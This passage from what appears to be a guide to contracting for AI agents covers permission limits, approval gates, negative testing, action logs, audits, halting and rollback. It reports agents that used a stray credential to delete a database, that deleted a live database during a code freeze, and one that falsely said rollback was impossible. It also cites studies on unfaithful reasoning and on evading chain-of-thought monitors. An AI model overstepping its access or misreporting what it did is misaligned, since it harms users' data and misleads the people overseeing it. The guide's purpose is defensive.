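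Two other terms would have mattered more. The first would restrict the agent to credentials issued to it and require the vendor to run it where it can't reach any other credentials. PocketOS would also have had to keep the token off that machine. The second belongs in the contract with Railway and would make every deletion reversible for a fixed period, however it was requested. A permission schedule agreed with an agent's vendor doesn't bind a cloud host, so a buyer should check its terms with the provider of each system on the list, including who has to restore lost data.

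The company with the invoice agent has a less obvious version of the same weakness. Its agent reads a mailbox, so it can also read password-reset emails for any bank or supplier website where someone registered with that address.

### What approval gates cost

Crane wants destructive operations to need a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. This is little work for an action that a company takes twice a year, but invoices arrive all day, and a person who approves hundreds of them will probably stop reading them.

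Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue* in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its coding agent. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are presumably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more informative test with dangerous commands, human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the software vendor Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

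Anthropic published these numbers in August 2026 to explain why it was making automatic approval the default on several of its plans. It has an interest in the result, since its agents do more work when nobody interrupts them, but other evidence supports the general finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. The study covers only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often review works.

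If the company's reviewers had been as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would have caught about 41 of the 300 duplicates and paid the other 259, at a cost of a little over $1 million. The comparison is rough, because spotting a bad command takes different skills from spotting a duplicate bill, and an accounts clerk could do much better with the right information. For example, the clerk could easily catch a duplicate if the approval request read "Pay this supplier $4,000 for invoice 1182, which we paid on May 6?" instead of just "Pay this supplier $4,000?"

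Checking each invoice separately won't catch some mistakes. If a supplier splits a $12,000 order into three bills of $4,000, each bill is within the $10,000 limit for payment without approval, but together they exceed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines this problem and tests four designs for an approval screen. The fullest design shows the details of the action, the relevant policy, the earlier actions linked to it and what they add up to. A buyer could ask for a screen like that, or have the payment service apply the limit to the whole purchase order.

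People may also review an agent's work more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, and Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully but click through the prompts. Plans may also be rejected more because they are more often wrong or a matter of taste. Still, the idea suits invoices. The accounts manager could approve one payment run a day instead of each payment, on a screen that compares the run's size with a normal day's. A weekend run would then wait until Monday, and a manager who normally approves a few dozen payments would have good reason to question 300.

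Gates also create a legal risk for the buyer. The outsourcing terms that Mayer Brown proposes exclude actions that the buyer's staff explicitly approved, so a careless click could move a loss from the vendor to the buyer. To limit this risk, the contract can provide that an approval covers only what the screen displayed. If the screen omitted the earlier payment, the manager's click wouldn't count as approval of a duplicate. Bristows adds that contracts should address what happens if the controls fail. A simple answer is to treat any payment that gets past a broken gate as an out-of-scope action under the liability clause.

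This is a reason to use few gates, reserve them for rare or unusual actions, and set automatic limits on everything else. South and colleagues arrive at a similar arrangement, in which fixed rules cover common situations and a person decides borderline or high-risk ones. The classifier's 89% is impressive compared with the human testers' results, but the classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, so a company that uses one should also keep the daily limit.

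### Testing what the agent refuses

Before accepting software, buyers normally test whether it does what it should. *Agentic AI contracts*, the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers' response to the PocketOS case, recommends also testing what an agent refuses to do, and making this "negative testing" a formal milestone in the contract. The firm would add to the specifications a binding list of prohibited actions, such as deleting data, changing security settings and altering audit logs.

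For the invoice agent, a tester could submit a bill the company has already paid, then the same bill with a hyphen added to its number. Other tests could use an invoice for $10,001, or one with hidden text asking for new bank details. The tester could also leave an old bank credential in a folder the agent can read and see whether the agent uses it, which would have been worth testing at PocketOS.

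One refusal proves little, and an agent can still make errors after a long run of refusals. If it makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a standard statistical rule of thumb lets the tester be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 perfect trials, the agent could still be paying about one duplicate bill in every hundred.

The buyer should test the limits separately from the model. If the contract's schedule sets a $10,000 payment limit, someone can use the agent's login to send the payment service a request for $14,000 and confirm that the service refuses it. This test would reveal whether the agent's bank login lacks the limit set in the schedule. A handful of such tests is enough, because ordinary code gives the same answer every time. The buyer can make part of the first year's fee depend on passing both these tests and the tests of the model.

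### Changes after signature

The company's agent might have passed all of these tests, because the update that led to the duplicates came later. An acceptance test applies only to the version the buyer tested, and a vendor of hosted software may release a new version the next week.

Lander & Rogers would put the agent's list of tools and permissions under *change control*, the procedure that IT departments use for changes to their networks. Anyone who wanted to give the agent access to another database or program would need written approval from a named person, such as the head of information security. This applies to the buyer's staff too, because an agent can become more dangerous without any change to its code, for example when an employee connects it to the payroll system. For updates that the vendor installs remotely, the firm recommends requiring the vendor to give written notice beforehand,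 get the buyer's consent above an agreed threshold, and roll back any change made without the required consent.

Vendors will object to the consent requirement, with some justification. A vendor that runs one version for all its customers can't hold an update back for one of them, and a security flaw may need a fix within hours. But the contract can let security fixes through at once and still require that new tools arrive switched off. It can also reduce the agent's authority temporarily after each update. If the agent could only draft payments until it had passed the refusal tests again, the faulty update would have produced 300 drafts and no loss. The company would spend a few hours approving payments manually after each release, and the vendor wouldn't have to delay the release.

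Changes to the underlying model are harder to control, because the vendor may not control them either. GSA's AI clause for US federal purchases is a useful source of wording. Will reports that under the clause, a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its output more biased, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. According to Zava's paragraph-by-paragraph reading, the notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what harmful effects the contractor found.

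The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so this isn't advance warning. If the invoice vendor released its update on a Friday and recognised the problem on Monday, it could wait until the following Monday to tell the company, after the money had gone. The duty also applies only when a change makes something worse. A new feature that lets an agent pay by card might improve its performance, and then the vendor may owe no notice. Zava would copy the duty into private contracts anyway, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. A private buyer should add advance notice of planned changes and rely on GSA's wording for problems vendors discover afterwards.

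When a contractor replaces a model, GSA's clause also gives the government time to try the successor. According to Zava, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to offer access to both models at once, for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 before a minor one. The government can also run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the means. Because the contractor owes only reasonable or best efforts, these rights are weaker than they first appear. Testing the working system is still valuable, because a new model can do well in a demonstration and then misread the buyer's own invoices.

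If an outside model provider retires a model, the contractor's duty is lighter still. It must pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make best efforts to offer the successor once it becomes available. When Anthropic retired one of its Claude Sonnet models, for example, it notified developers on September 30, 2026 that the model would stop working on November 30, 61 days later. A vendor that used its full five business days would have told its customers on October 7, leaving them 54 days. A 30-day trial would fit only if the vendor had its agent running on the new model within about three weeks of telling them.

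Zava warns that an evaluation period is "just a countdown" for a buyer without its own tests. The company can use the refusal tests from the acceptance stage, along with a few hundred past invoices whose correct treatment it knows. It should keep these on its own systems, because vendors retire testing tools as well as models. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on the same day that Anthropic's model retired.

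The buyer also needs a remedy if the successor model fails the test. The provider will retire the old model on schedule whatever the result, so a right only to reject the successor could leave the buyer with no agent. A more useful clause would let the buyer restrict the agent to drafting, at a lower fee, until the successor passes, and cancel without penalty if that takes longer than an agreed period, such as 60 days.

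## Action logs and the right to inspect them

The company needs an *action log* to find out why its agent treated 300 old invoices as new ones. An action log is a time-stamped record of what an agent did, with which permission and on whose instruction.

Craig Auge of the law firm Vorys writes in *Agentic AI – Sliding Toward Services on the Contracting Spectrum* that a log lets the customer work out what went wrong, explain it to the people affected and keep it from happening again. A log may not prevent a bad payment, but it can help the company explain the error to suppliers when it asks for its money back.

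### What an entry should contain

Olga Mack, who runs the contract-rating firm TermScout, writes in Above the Law that a buyer should be able to answer five questions after any action: what the agent did, what triggered it, which system it touched, when, and whether a person validated it. She offers these as a minimum. In the case of the duplicate payments, the company could answer all five for each payment and still not know whether the fault lay in the vendor's update, the model or its own data.

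A fuller entry for one of the 300 payments might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Saturday, May 16, 02:14:07 UTC | What happened, and in what order |
| Agent and model version | Agent 4.2, installed May 15; the model's exact version, unchanged since March | Whose component had changed |
| Instruction | Accounts manager's standing instruction to pay invoices when due | Who set the task |
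| Permission relied on | Pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 per invoice | Whether the schedule allowed the payment |
| Tool called | Payment service, "send payment" | Which system carried out the action |
| Inputs | Invoice 1182 for $4,000; supplier on the approved list; search of payment history for "INV-1182", no match | Whose component failed |
| Result | $4,000 sent, with the bank's reference number | What happened |
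| Approver | None; the schedule required none | Whether the payment skipped an approval gate |

In this sample, the update has made the agent reread old emails and add a prefix to each invoice number. The company paid the same bill on May 6 under the number 1182, so the duplicate check finds nothing when it searches for "INV-1182". The May 6 entry would show version 4.1 searching for "1182", and comparing the two entries points to the update as the cause of the missed duplicate. If the log recorded only that the duplicate check had passed, it would be accurate but would give the company almost no help in finding that cause.

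The version field needs the model's exact version as well as its name. The permission field should identify the line of the schedule that the agent relied on and the edition in force at the time. Otherwise the parties may argue over a limit that somebody raised after the agent acted.

Some agents divide work among themselves. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects, with one entry for every handoff between agents. If one agent reads invoices and another pays them, the handoff entry would show which one added the prefix.

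The log should also include failed attempts and files that the agent only read. At PocketOS, the coding agent found a powerful credential in an unrelated file before it deleted the database. A log of only completed changes would have started with the deletion and omitted the discovery of the credential, which was the most useful clue.

Ordinary software should write the entire action log, at the point where the agent calls a tool. If the model writes its own log, the log can contain the same mistakes as the work.

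### Who holds the log, and for how long

The vendor of a hosted agent normally holds the log, simply because the agent runs on its servers. The contract can change that. For the invoice agent, the terms might be:

| Choice | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Who holds it | The vendor keeps the log and copies each entry to the buyer's own storage within five minutes |
| Access | The buyer can read the log at any time, and gets the vendor's related technical records within two working days of asking |
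| Retention | Six years for payment entries, six months for full copies of what the agent read, and no deletion during a dispute |
| Alteration | Neither the agent nor the vendor's staff can edit or delete an entry before its retention period ends |
| Export | A common machine-readable format, with a description of every field |
| Termination | A complete copy within ten days, before the vendor deletes anything |

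Mack warns against contracts that promise "logs upon request", which is inadequate when a buyer needs to reconstruct an event. Logs supplied on request also don't help the buyer stop the event sooner. With a live copy, the company could have set a rule to message the accounts manager after ten payments on a weekend. Ten duplicates come to about $40,000. The manager would still have had to read the message, but a log that arrived on Wednesday would have come too late to stop the payments.

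The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give public buyers a partial version of these terms. Under Article 5, the system must record events automatically over its lifetime. The supplier must keep the logs under its control for the duration of the agreement and hand them over without delay when it ends. An optional paragraph gives the buyer real-time access. The instructions for use must also describe, where relevant, how the buyer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

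The article is weaker on what the logs must contain. It asks for traceability "appropriate to the Intended Purpose" and specifically mentions events that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and events that may lead to a substantial modification of the system. Paying a wholesaler twice fits neither category, so a buyer that adopts the clause for an agent should attach its own list of log fields and include the optional paragraph.

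GSA's clause for US federal purchases specifies the contents of the record in more detail, though GSA softened it during drafting. The March draft required a summary of the agent's steps, including the reasons for choosing one model over another and direct links to the sources used. The June draft still required an auditable summary (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). According to Zava, the final clause covers intermediate actions, routing between models, retrieval sources and access by human reviewers, but only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. The contractor must provide the summary through a documented programming interface, along with an administrative audit trail. If a required capability doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor can supply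 a temporary alternative and make best efforts to build it.

The words "to the extent" matter because they reduce what a vendor owes if its agent records little. Zava would pull one summary during the pilot and check what is missing, which takes little effort and is probably more informative than another round of drafting.

How long to keep the log depends on how late a dispute can start. Both of GSA's 2026 drafts required contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident. But a faulty update that makes an agent pay bills twice isn't necessarily a security incident, and a company might not discover a few duplicate payments until its annual audit. The table uses six years because English law allows that long for most contract claims. Keeping every document the agent read for six years would cost more and put more information at risk, so those documents can be deleted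 sooner unless somebody has raised a dispute.

A buyer can detect edits to the log if each entry includes a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the contents of the previous entry. If someone later edits the entry for May 16, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A vendor that holds the whole log could hide the edit by recalculating every later fingerprint too. If the vendor sends the newest fingerprint to the buyer each day, the buyer can detect any later rewriting of earlier entries. This method can't reveal an entry that was false when the software wrote it, but for payments, the buyer can check the log against the bank's records.

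The March draft has wording on exports worth copying. It required tools for exporting all government data in open formats such as JSON or XML, with enough detail for another system to reconstruct the records and the relationships between them. A vendor could otherwise provide the log as 300 screenshots, which nobody could search or sort.

Data clauses tend to require the vendor to delete the customer's data when the contract ends, and logs contain a lot of that data. The March draft counted logs as government data and required deletion unless the government directed otherwise in writing. GSA's final clause still requires deletion, including of copies and backups. If the company in the invented case had copied such a clause and then cancelled on Monday afternoon, it could have caused its own evidence to be destroyed. The contract should require the vendor to hand over the logs before deleting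 them, and should suspend deletion while any claim is open.

### The AI Act's log duties

European law will require logs for some agents whatever the contract says. Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the vendors, to build in automatic recording of events so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and organisations that use the system, respectively, to keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides differently.

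Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026 and moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

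The company with the invoice agent can't rely on these rules, because paying suppliers isn't a high-risk use. The rules do cover a hiring agent, but Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs under a party's own control, and neither entitles the buyer to a copy of the vendor's logs. If the vendor of a hosted agent holds all the logs, the buyer may have almost none to keep. If the contract requires the vendor to copy each entry to the buyer, the buyer also takes on the legal duty to keep those copies, but having the evidence is worth it.

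### Records the vendor can't reach

The vendor has the same problem with its model provider. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that a firm using another company's model through an API typically has no access to logs generated on the provider's side. With cloud services, it may have partial access or none. Schnurr suggests that providers disclose whether such logs exist and share relevant ones when the firm suspects a risk, with safeguards for trade secrets. This proposal concerns high-risk systems, for which Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement on information and assistance. The vendor of an invoice agent would have to negotiate these terms itself.

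Schnurr also expects firms to stop cooperating voluntarily after something serious has gone wrong. That seems right, since each firm then has a reason to say as little as possible. So the vendor should record everything it sends to the model and everything that comes back, with times and versions. The buyer would then rarely need the provider's own records, except for events that happen entirely on the provider's side, such as a safety filter altering a response or a switch to a different version of the model. The vendor can promise only to ask the provider about those events, unless their contract gives the vendor a right to an answer.

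### Why a stated reason isn't proof

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not explain why they acted. Zava quotes GSA's final clause, which states that the summary it requires is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

Research supports the warning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without hints about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25% of these cases, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument that left out the hint.

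Both models are old by now, and they were tested on quiz questions rather than invoices. Written reasoning also appears to be more reliable when a model needs it to complete the task. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Deciding that an invoice is new takes hardly any reasoning, so the written reasoning behind the duplicate payments is less reliable.

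An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker evidence. When PocketOS's agent quoted the rule it had broken, it was producing new text about a past event. That text may be correct, but a buyer shouldn't accept it in place of the log.

A better test is to run the step again. With the same agent version, model and inputs, the vendor can submit the invoice as "1182" and as "INV-1182", several times each, and see whether the payments change. This gives evidence about the cause that doesn't depend on anything the model wrote about itself. The test requires the original model, so a vendor that depended on the Claude Sonnet model that Anthropic retired on November 30 could not have repeated it in December. The contract should give the buyer a right to ask for a rerun and set a deadline in days.

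### Personal data and secrets in the log

A detailed log is also a liability because it holds personal data. The invoice agent's log contains the names and bank details of sole traders, and it records which employee approved what and when. Under the GDPR, a company may keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The log can often store a reference to the invoice and a fingerprint of its contents, while the invoice stays in the accounting system under its normal access rules. The fingerprint still proves which version of the document the agent read.

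Logs can reveal both sides' secrets. Some entries may expose the vendor's built-in instructions, which competitors would like to see, and others show whom the buyer buys from and at what price.

GSA's clause addresses the buyer's side more carefully than most. Its March draft said that technical data, such as processing times, didn't belong to the government if it contained no "government usage context", but didn't define that phrase. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the final clause defines it to cover records that directly reveal how the government works, as well as records that support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

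The definition's inclusion of workloads is important for logs because even a list of times and message sizes, with no invoices or names, could reveal that an agency was preparing for something if its nightly activity rose suddenly. Jessica Tillipman told Will that the definition helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and letting vendors maintain their products, but that much work remains. Vendors need some of this data to find faults, so banning all use of it would make the agent worse.

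A private buyer could let the vendor use the log only to run, secure and repair the buyer's own service, and to defend itself in a dispute. The buyer could also adopt a term from the March draft, which required contractors to log and justify any human access to government data and to let the government see that record. The buyer would then know if someone at the vendor had been reading its supplier prices.

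### Three ways to audit

Sometimes the buyer needs more than a log, because it has to check how the vendor tests updates or who can change the agent's settings. The buyer can carry out the inspection itself, send an independent auditor, or accept a certificate the vendor already has.

| Audit by | What it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | Its own log, the vendor's documents and interviews with staff | The buyer may lack the expertise, and the vendor will withhold secrets |
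| An independent auditor | All of this, plus confidential instructions, code and signs of the same fault at other customers | Cost and delay |
| Certificate | The vendor's general controls at a past date or over a past period | It rarely explains one customer's failure |

The EU clauses cover the first two fairly completely. Under Article 20, the public buyer can audit once per calendar year, or in relation to any substantial modification, and can have an independent auditor do all or part of the work. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. If the audit finds defects, the supplier must fix them within a reasonable period that the buyer sets, or it is automatically in default. The buyer may publish the conclusions.

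The buyer pays for its auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier failed to perform its obligations. This rule is sensible because it discourages needless audits without making a wronged buyer cover the supplier's costs. A private buyer could also recover the auditor's bill in that case.

Vendors reasonably object to audits by every customer. A firm with 100 customers could face 100 inspections a year, with most customers asking the same questions and each possibly learning something about the others. That is why banks needed their regulators' backing to win inspection rights from cloud firms. Certificates solve this problem at low cost. In a SOC 2 report, for instance, an accounting firm assesses a vendor's controls over security and related matters, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages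 its AI. Either might show that the vendor has a procedure for testing updates, but normally not whether the vendor followed it on May 15.

After a failure, an independent auditor is the most useful of the three. Schnurr proposes using a trusted third party for information too sensitive to give directly to a customer, and thinks contracts can provide for this even though the AI Act gives no separate legal basis for it. In the invented case, the auditor could read the vendor's confidential instructions, look for the same prefix error at other customers, and report the cause to the company without disclosing the instructions or the customers' names.

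A full audit could easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a contract worth $240,000 a year. The company would do better to accept a certificate in ordinary years and reserve the independent audit for defined events, such as wrong payments above $50,000 or a failure to deliver the log on time. Because choosing an auditor can take weeks, the vendor would have to preserve the relevant records and the old agent version from the moment the company gives notice.

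## Stopping the agent and reversing its actions

On Monday, May 18, the accounts manager discovers that 300 invoices were paid twice. The agent is still running, the ledger includes the duplicate payments, and suppliers have $1.2 million they aren't owed.

Contracts often combine three separate duties in one promise to stop and fix errors: halting the agent, restoring the systems it changed, and offsetting the effects that nobody can undo. Different firms may have to perform each duty. If an agent pays suppliers by mistake, for example, the company using it can halt it and whoever runs the accounting software can restore the ledger, but only the suppliers can return the money.

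### Halting

In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), an engineer warns that an agent that has made one wrong decision may make things worse by acting on it. The duplicate payments were a simpler problem, but they also continued. If the agent spread them evenly over 48 hours, it made about six an hour, at a cost of $25,000.

In the sample permission schedule, any of three named people can disable the agent's login without asking the vendor. The contract should also require the vendor to halt the agent when one of them asks or when the vendor discovers a fault, even if it does so at another customer. The vendor's power to halt the agent for other reasons should be narrow, because switching it off during a dispute over fees could leave the company's suppliers unpaid.

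Disabling an agent's login may not stop all of its actions. The bank may already have payments queued for the next morning, and some services accept an access token until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it. If tokens last a day, the agent could keep making payments for up to 24 hours. The contract should therefore define a halt by its effect. For example, it could require that within five minutes of a stop order, the agent starts no new actions and the payment service holds everything the agent has scheduled. The buyer can test this before accepting the product and repeat the test twice a year, preferably on a weekend.

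Suppose an alert had reached the accounts manager after the tenth duplicate payment. If the agent had been stopped within 15 minutes, it would have made about two more, for a total of $48,000. If stopping it had taken four hours, it would have made another 25, for a total of $140,000. Some errors happen too fast for any halt, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took about nine seconds and could have been prevented only by a limit set beforehand.

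The European Commission's model clauses for high-risk AI require the supplier to build in a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets people halt the system "in a safe state". The clauses don't define a safe state or set a deadline for reaching it. An optional paragraph refers to an annex of oversight measures, where a public buyer could add both.

GSA's AI clause for US federal purchases gives the buyer a broader right. Will reports that the government can suspend use of the language model at any time. It doesn't have to prove a fault first, so it can act before anyone knows the cause of a problem. But the right covers only the model, and an agent also includes ordinary software that may keep sending payments the model approved earlier. A private buyer's clause should instead cover "the agent and every action it has scheduled".

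### Half-finished tasks

Stopping an agent carelessly can cause the error the stop was meant to prevent. If the agent is halted after it pays an invoice but before it records the payment, the ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again when someone restarts it.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem, in which a connection drops after a service has carried out an instruction but before the agent receives confirmation. They ran each simulated office task with and without this fault to separate agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, used in an agent that simply retried, completed 81% of the tasks without the fault. With the fault, it recovered properly in only 21% of the cases it could otherwise complete and produced duplicate effects in 66% of all trials.

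The remedy was mostly in the services the agent used, not in the model. When every service recognised and ignored repeated requests, Gemini and a second commercial model, GLM-5.2, together recovered in 97% of the cases they could otherwise complete, with no duplicates. This is good evidence for having the payment service check each invoice's unique reference. But when the fault occurred partway through a change with several steps, neither retrying nor ignoring repeated requests worked in any of the four tasks tested. Checking the system's state before retrying worked in one of the four.

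The study used only 12 test tasks, all in mock systems, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real accounts department. It still suggests that a contract's definition of a "safe state" should require the vendor to list every unfinished task after a halt and label each one as not started, partly done, or sent but unconfirmed. Nobody should restart the agent until a person has checked the partly done and unconfirmed tasks against the bank's records.

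### Fees during a halt

The contract should also state whether the buyer pays for an agent it has switched off. At $240,000 a year, the fees for a two-week halt are about $9,200.

The fairest rule is probably to suspend the fee when the buyer stops the agent because it reasonably suspects a fault, and to let the vendor bill for that period later if the buyer turns out to have caused the problem. A buyer that stops the agent for its own convenience should keep paying. If the vendor resists suspending the fee, the buyer can concede, because the fee is small compared with the losses that a right to stop freely and immediately can prevent. But the buyer should refuse any term that requires it to prove a fault before stopping the agent.

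### Which actions can be undone

*Rollback* restores a system to its state before an action. When rollback is impossible, a *compensating action* offsets the effect, as a refund offsets a payment. Engineers also call this a compensating transaction.

The buyer and vendor should sort the agent's actions before it starts work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes three classes, for actions that a later step can offset fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last class. For the invoice agent and similar products, the sorting might look like this:

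| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Precaution | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database edit | Yes | Save the old value | Put the old value back |
| Payment | Partly | Delay its release | Ask for a refund or credit |
| Email | No | Hold it until the whole task is complete | Send a correction |
| Deletion without a backup | No | Make a copy first, or hide the data for 30 days before erasing it | Rebuild from other records |

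Payments are the hardest actions to classify as reversible or irreversible. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working at once, tags them as unrecoverable, along with external email. That is the safer label when drafting the contract, because a refund depends on someone outside it. In practice, a known supplier that expects more business is much more likely to refund a payment than a stranger is.

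### Methods of reversal

A *snapshot* is a copy of a whole system at one moment. Restoring one works well if the agent has wrecked a database and little else has happened since. It would work badly for the duplicate payments, because restoring Friday's ledger would erase every correct entry made since then, along with the record of 300 payments that did leave the bank. The accounts would look right while $1.2 million was missing. The company needs to keep the existing entries and add new ones showing what each supplier owes it.

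A more precise method is to save the information needed to reverse each action just before the agent takes it. In *CoAgent*, a tool that deletes a database first saves its structure and contents, and comes with a script to restore them. The design discards these copies once the agent's session is complete. If an error looks like success, as the duplicate payments did all weekend, the copies could be gone before anyone notices it, so the contract should state how long the vendor keeps them.

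Other methods delay the effect. With *staged changes*, the agent works on a draft, and software checks the draft before applying it. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) extends this to whole tasks, so that the check covers both the individual steps and how they combine. With *delayed execution*, the agent issues the instruction, but another system waits before carrying it out. If the payment service had held every payment until the end of the next working day, the accounts manager could still have cancelled all 300 duplicates on Monday morning. Few suppliers would notice a day's delay, though the company might miss an occasional discount for early payment.

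*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compared delaying an agent's actions with trying to reverse them afterwards. In 500 trials, an agent tried to send an email that it should have withheld, for instance because another step had failed. A system that relied on compensating actions let 400 of the emails through. A system that held each email until the task was complete let none through, and it still delivered all 500 valid emails in a control test.

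The method depends on correct labels. When the researchers misclassified the emails, the same system released 300 of 500. A buyer should therefore put the list of classes in the permission schedule and make the vendor responsible for applying it. Holding actions also can't guarantee that two outside systems act together. If an agent pays a supplier and the confirming email then fails, the payment has already been made.

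Actions that aren't stopped in time still need compensating actions to undo them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each action with one that reverses it, such as booking a flight and cancelling it. Ordinary software logs what the agent does and, if a failure can't be fixed by retries or alternatives, runs the compensating actions in reverse order. On complex problems, this was 1.5 to 8 times better in both time and model usage than having a language model work out the recovery.

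If the software can't find a way to undo an action, it assumes the action had no effect. That assumption would be dangerous in a contract, which should instead treat any action without a tested way to undo it as irreversible and require approval before the agent takes it.

### Whether agents can repair their own mistakes

A vendor might propose that the agent reverse its own actions. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. The researchers recorded a successful run, led the agent off course partway through, and checked whether it could return to the earlier state. Agents that just continued the task rarely did. When the researchers used a separate recovery procedure and gave the agent the state to restore, the success rate rose more than tenfold. Poor recovery attempts could make matters worse.

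The researchers checked whether a rollback had worked by replaying the remaining steps of the original run and confirming that the outcome was the same, because two screens can look identical while a hidden setting differs. A company testing rollback in its accounts should likewise check the balances and also process a few invoices after the restoration.

There is still little research on reversing an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Undoing effects on outside systems, such as payments, was rarer still. The survey covers research, not commercial products, but a buyer should ask any vendor that advertises an "undo" feature to demonstrate it on the buyer's own systems.

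### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosts the programs the agent builds. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

SaaStr's account of the problems lists eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to live data while it was developing the program. Lemkin's team had never imagined that the test and live versions shared a database. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that reached the real records.

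When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, as he wrote in a July 18 post that LatestLY reproduces.

Nobody has established why the agent gave that answer. Fortune says the agent may have made it up or lacked information about the recovery options. For a contract, the reason matters less than the risk that a customer will believe such an answer. Lemkin might have spent weeks rebuilding his data by hand, or closed the account and lost the backups. An agent's message about what is recoverable shouldn't count as notice from the vendor. The contract should require a named person at the vendor to confirm within an hour or two which copies exist, and to stop any from expiring.

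Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" on July 20 and said it should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The separation began as a test feature that, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, gives developers a separate database by default. The separation was the most useful change because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

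According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers can now restore a live database to an earlier moment, up to 7 days back on the Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. They need to choose the right feature, because an ordinary rollback restores the program and, if the user selects it, the development database, but Replit warns that it doesn't automatically restore the live one.

Masad made his promises after Lemkin's posts had attracted a lot of attention. A company with fewer followers might not get the same response, so it would do better to have the backups and the help written into its contract.

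### Recovery targets

Cloud contracts have two standard measures for recovery. The *recovery-time objective* is the longest a system may stay out of use after a failure. The *recovery-point objective* is the largest amount of recent data the customer may lose, measured in time. If a host copies a database every hour, a crash can destroy up to an hour's work, so the recovery point is one hour. PocketOS's recovery point appeared to be three months until its host found a newer copy.

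Both measures rely on people noticing the failure when it happens. An outage is obvious, but an agent can make wrong entries for weeks while every system appears healthy, and each new backup will contain the errors. A contract for an agent therefore also needs to state how far back the customer can restore data. Replit's 28 days would be plenty for a deleted database but not for duplicate payments that an accountant finds at the end of the year.

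| Target | Possible term for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Recovery time | Within 4 hours of a halt, staff can pay bills manually or with the previous version of the agent |
| Recovery point | Restoring the ledger loses no more than 15 minutes of correct entries |
| History | The accounting host can reconstruct the ledger at any moment in the past 13 months |
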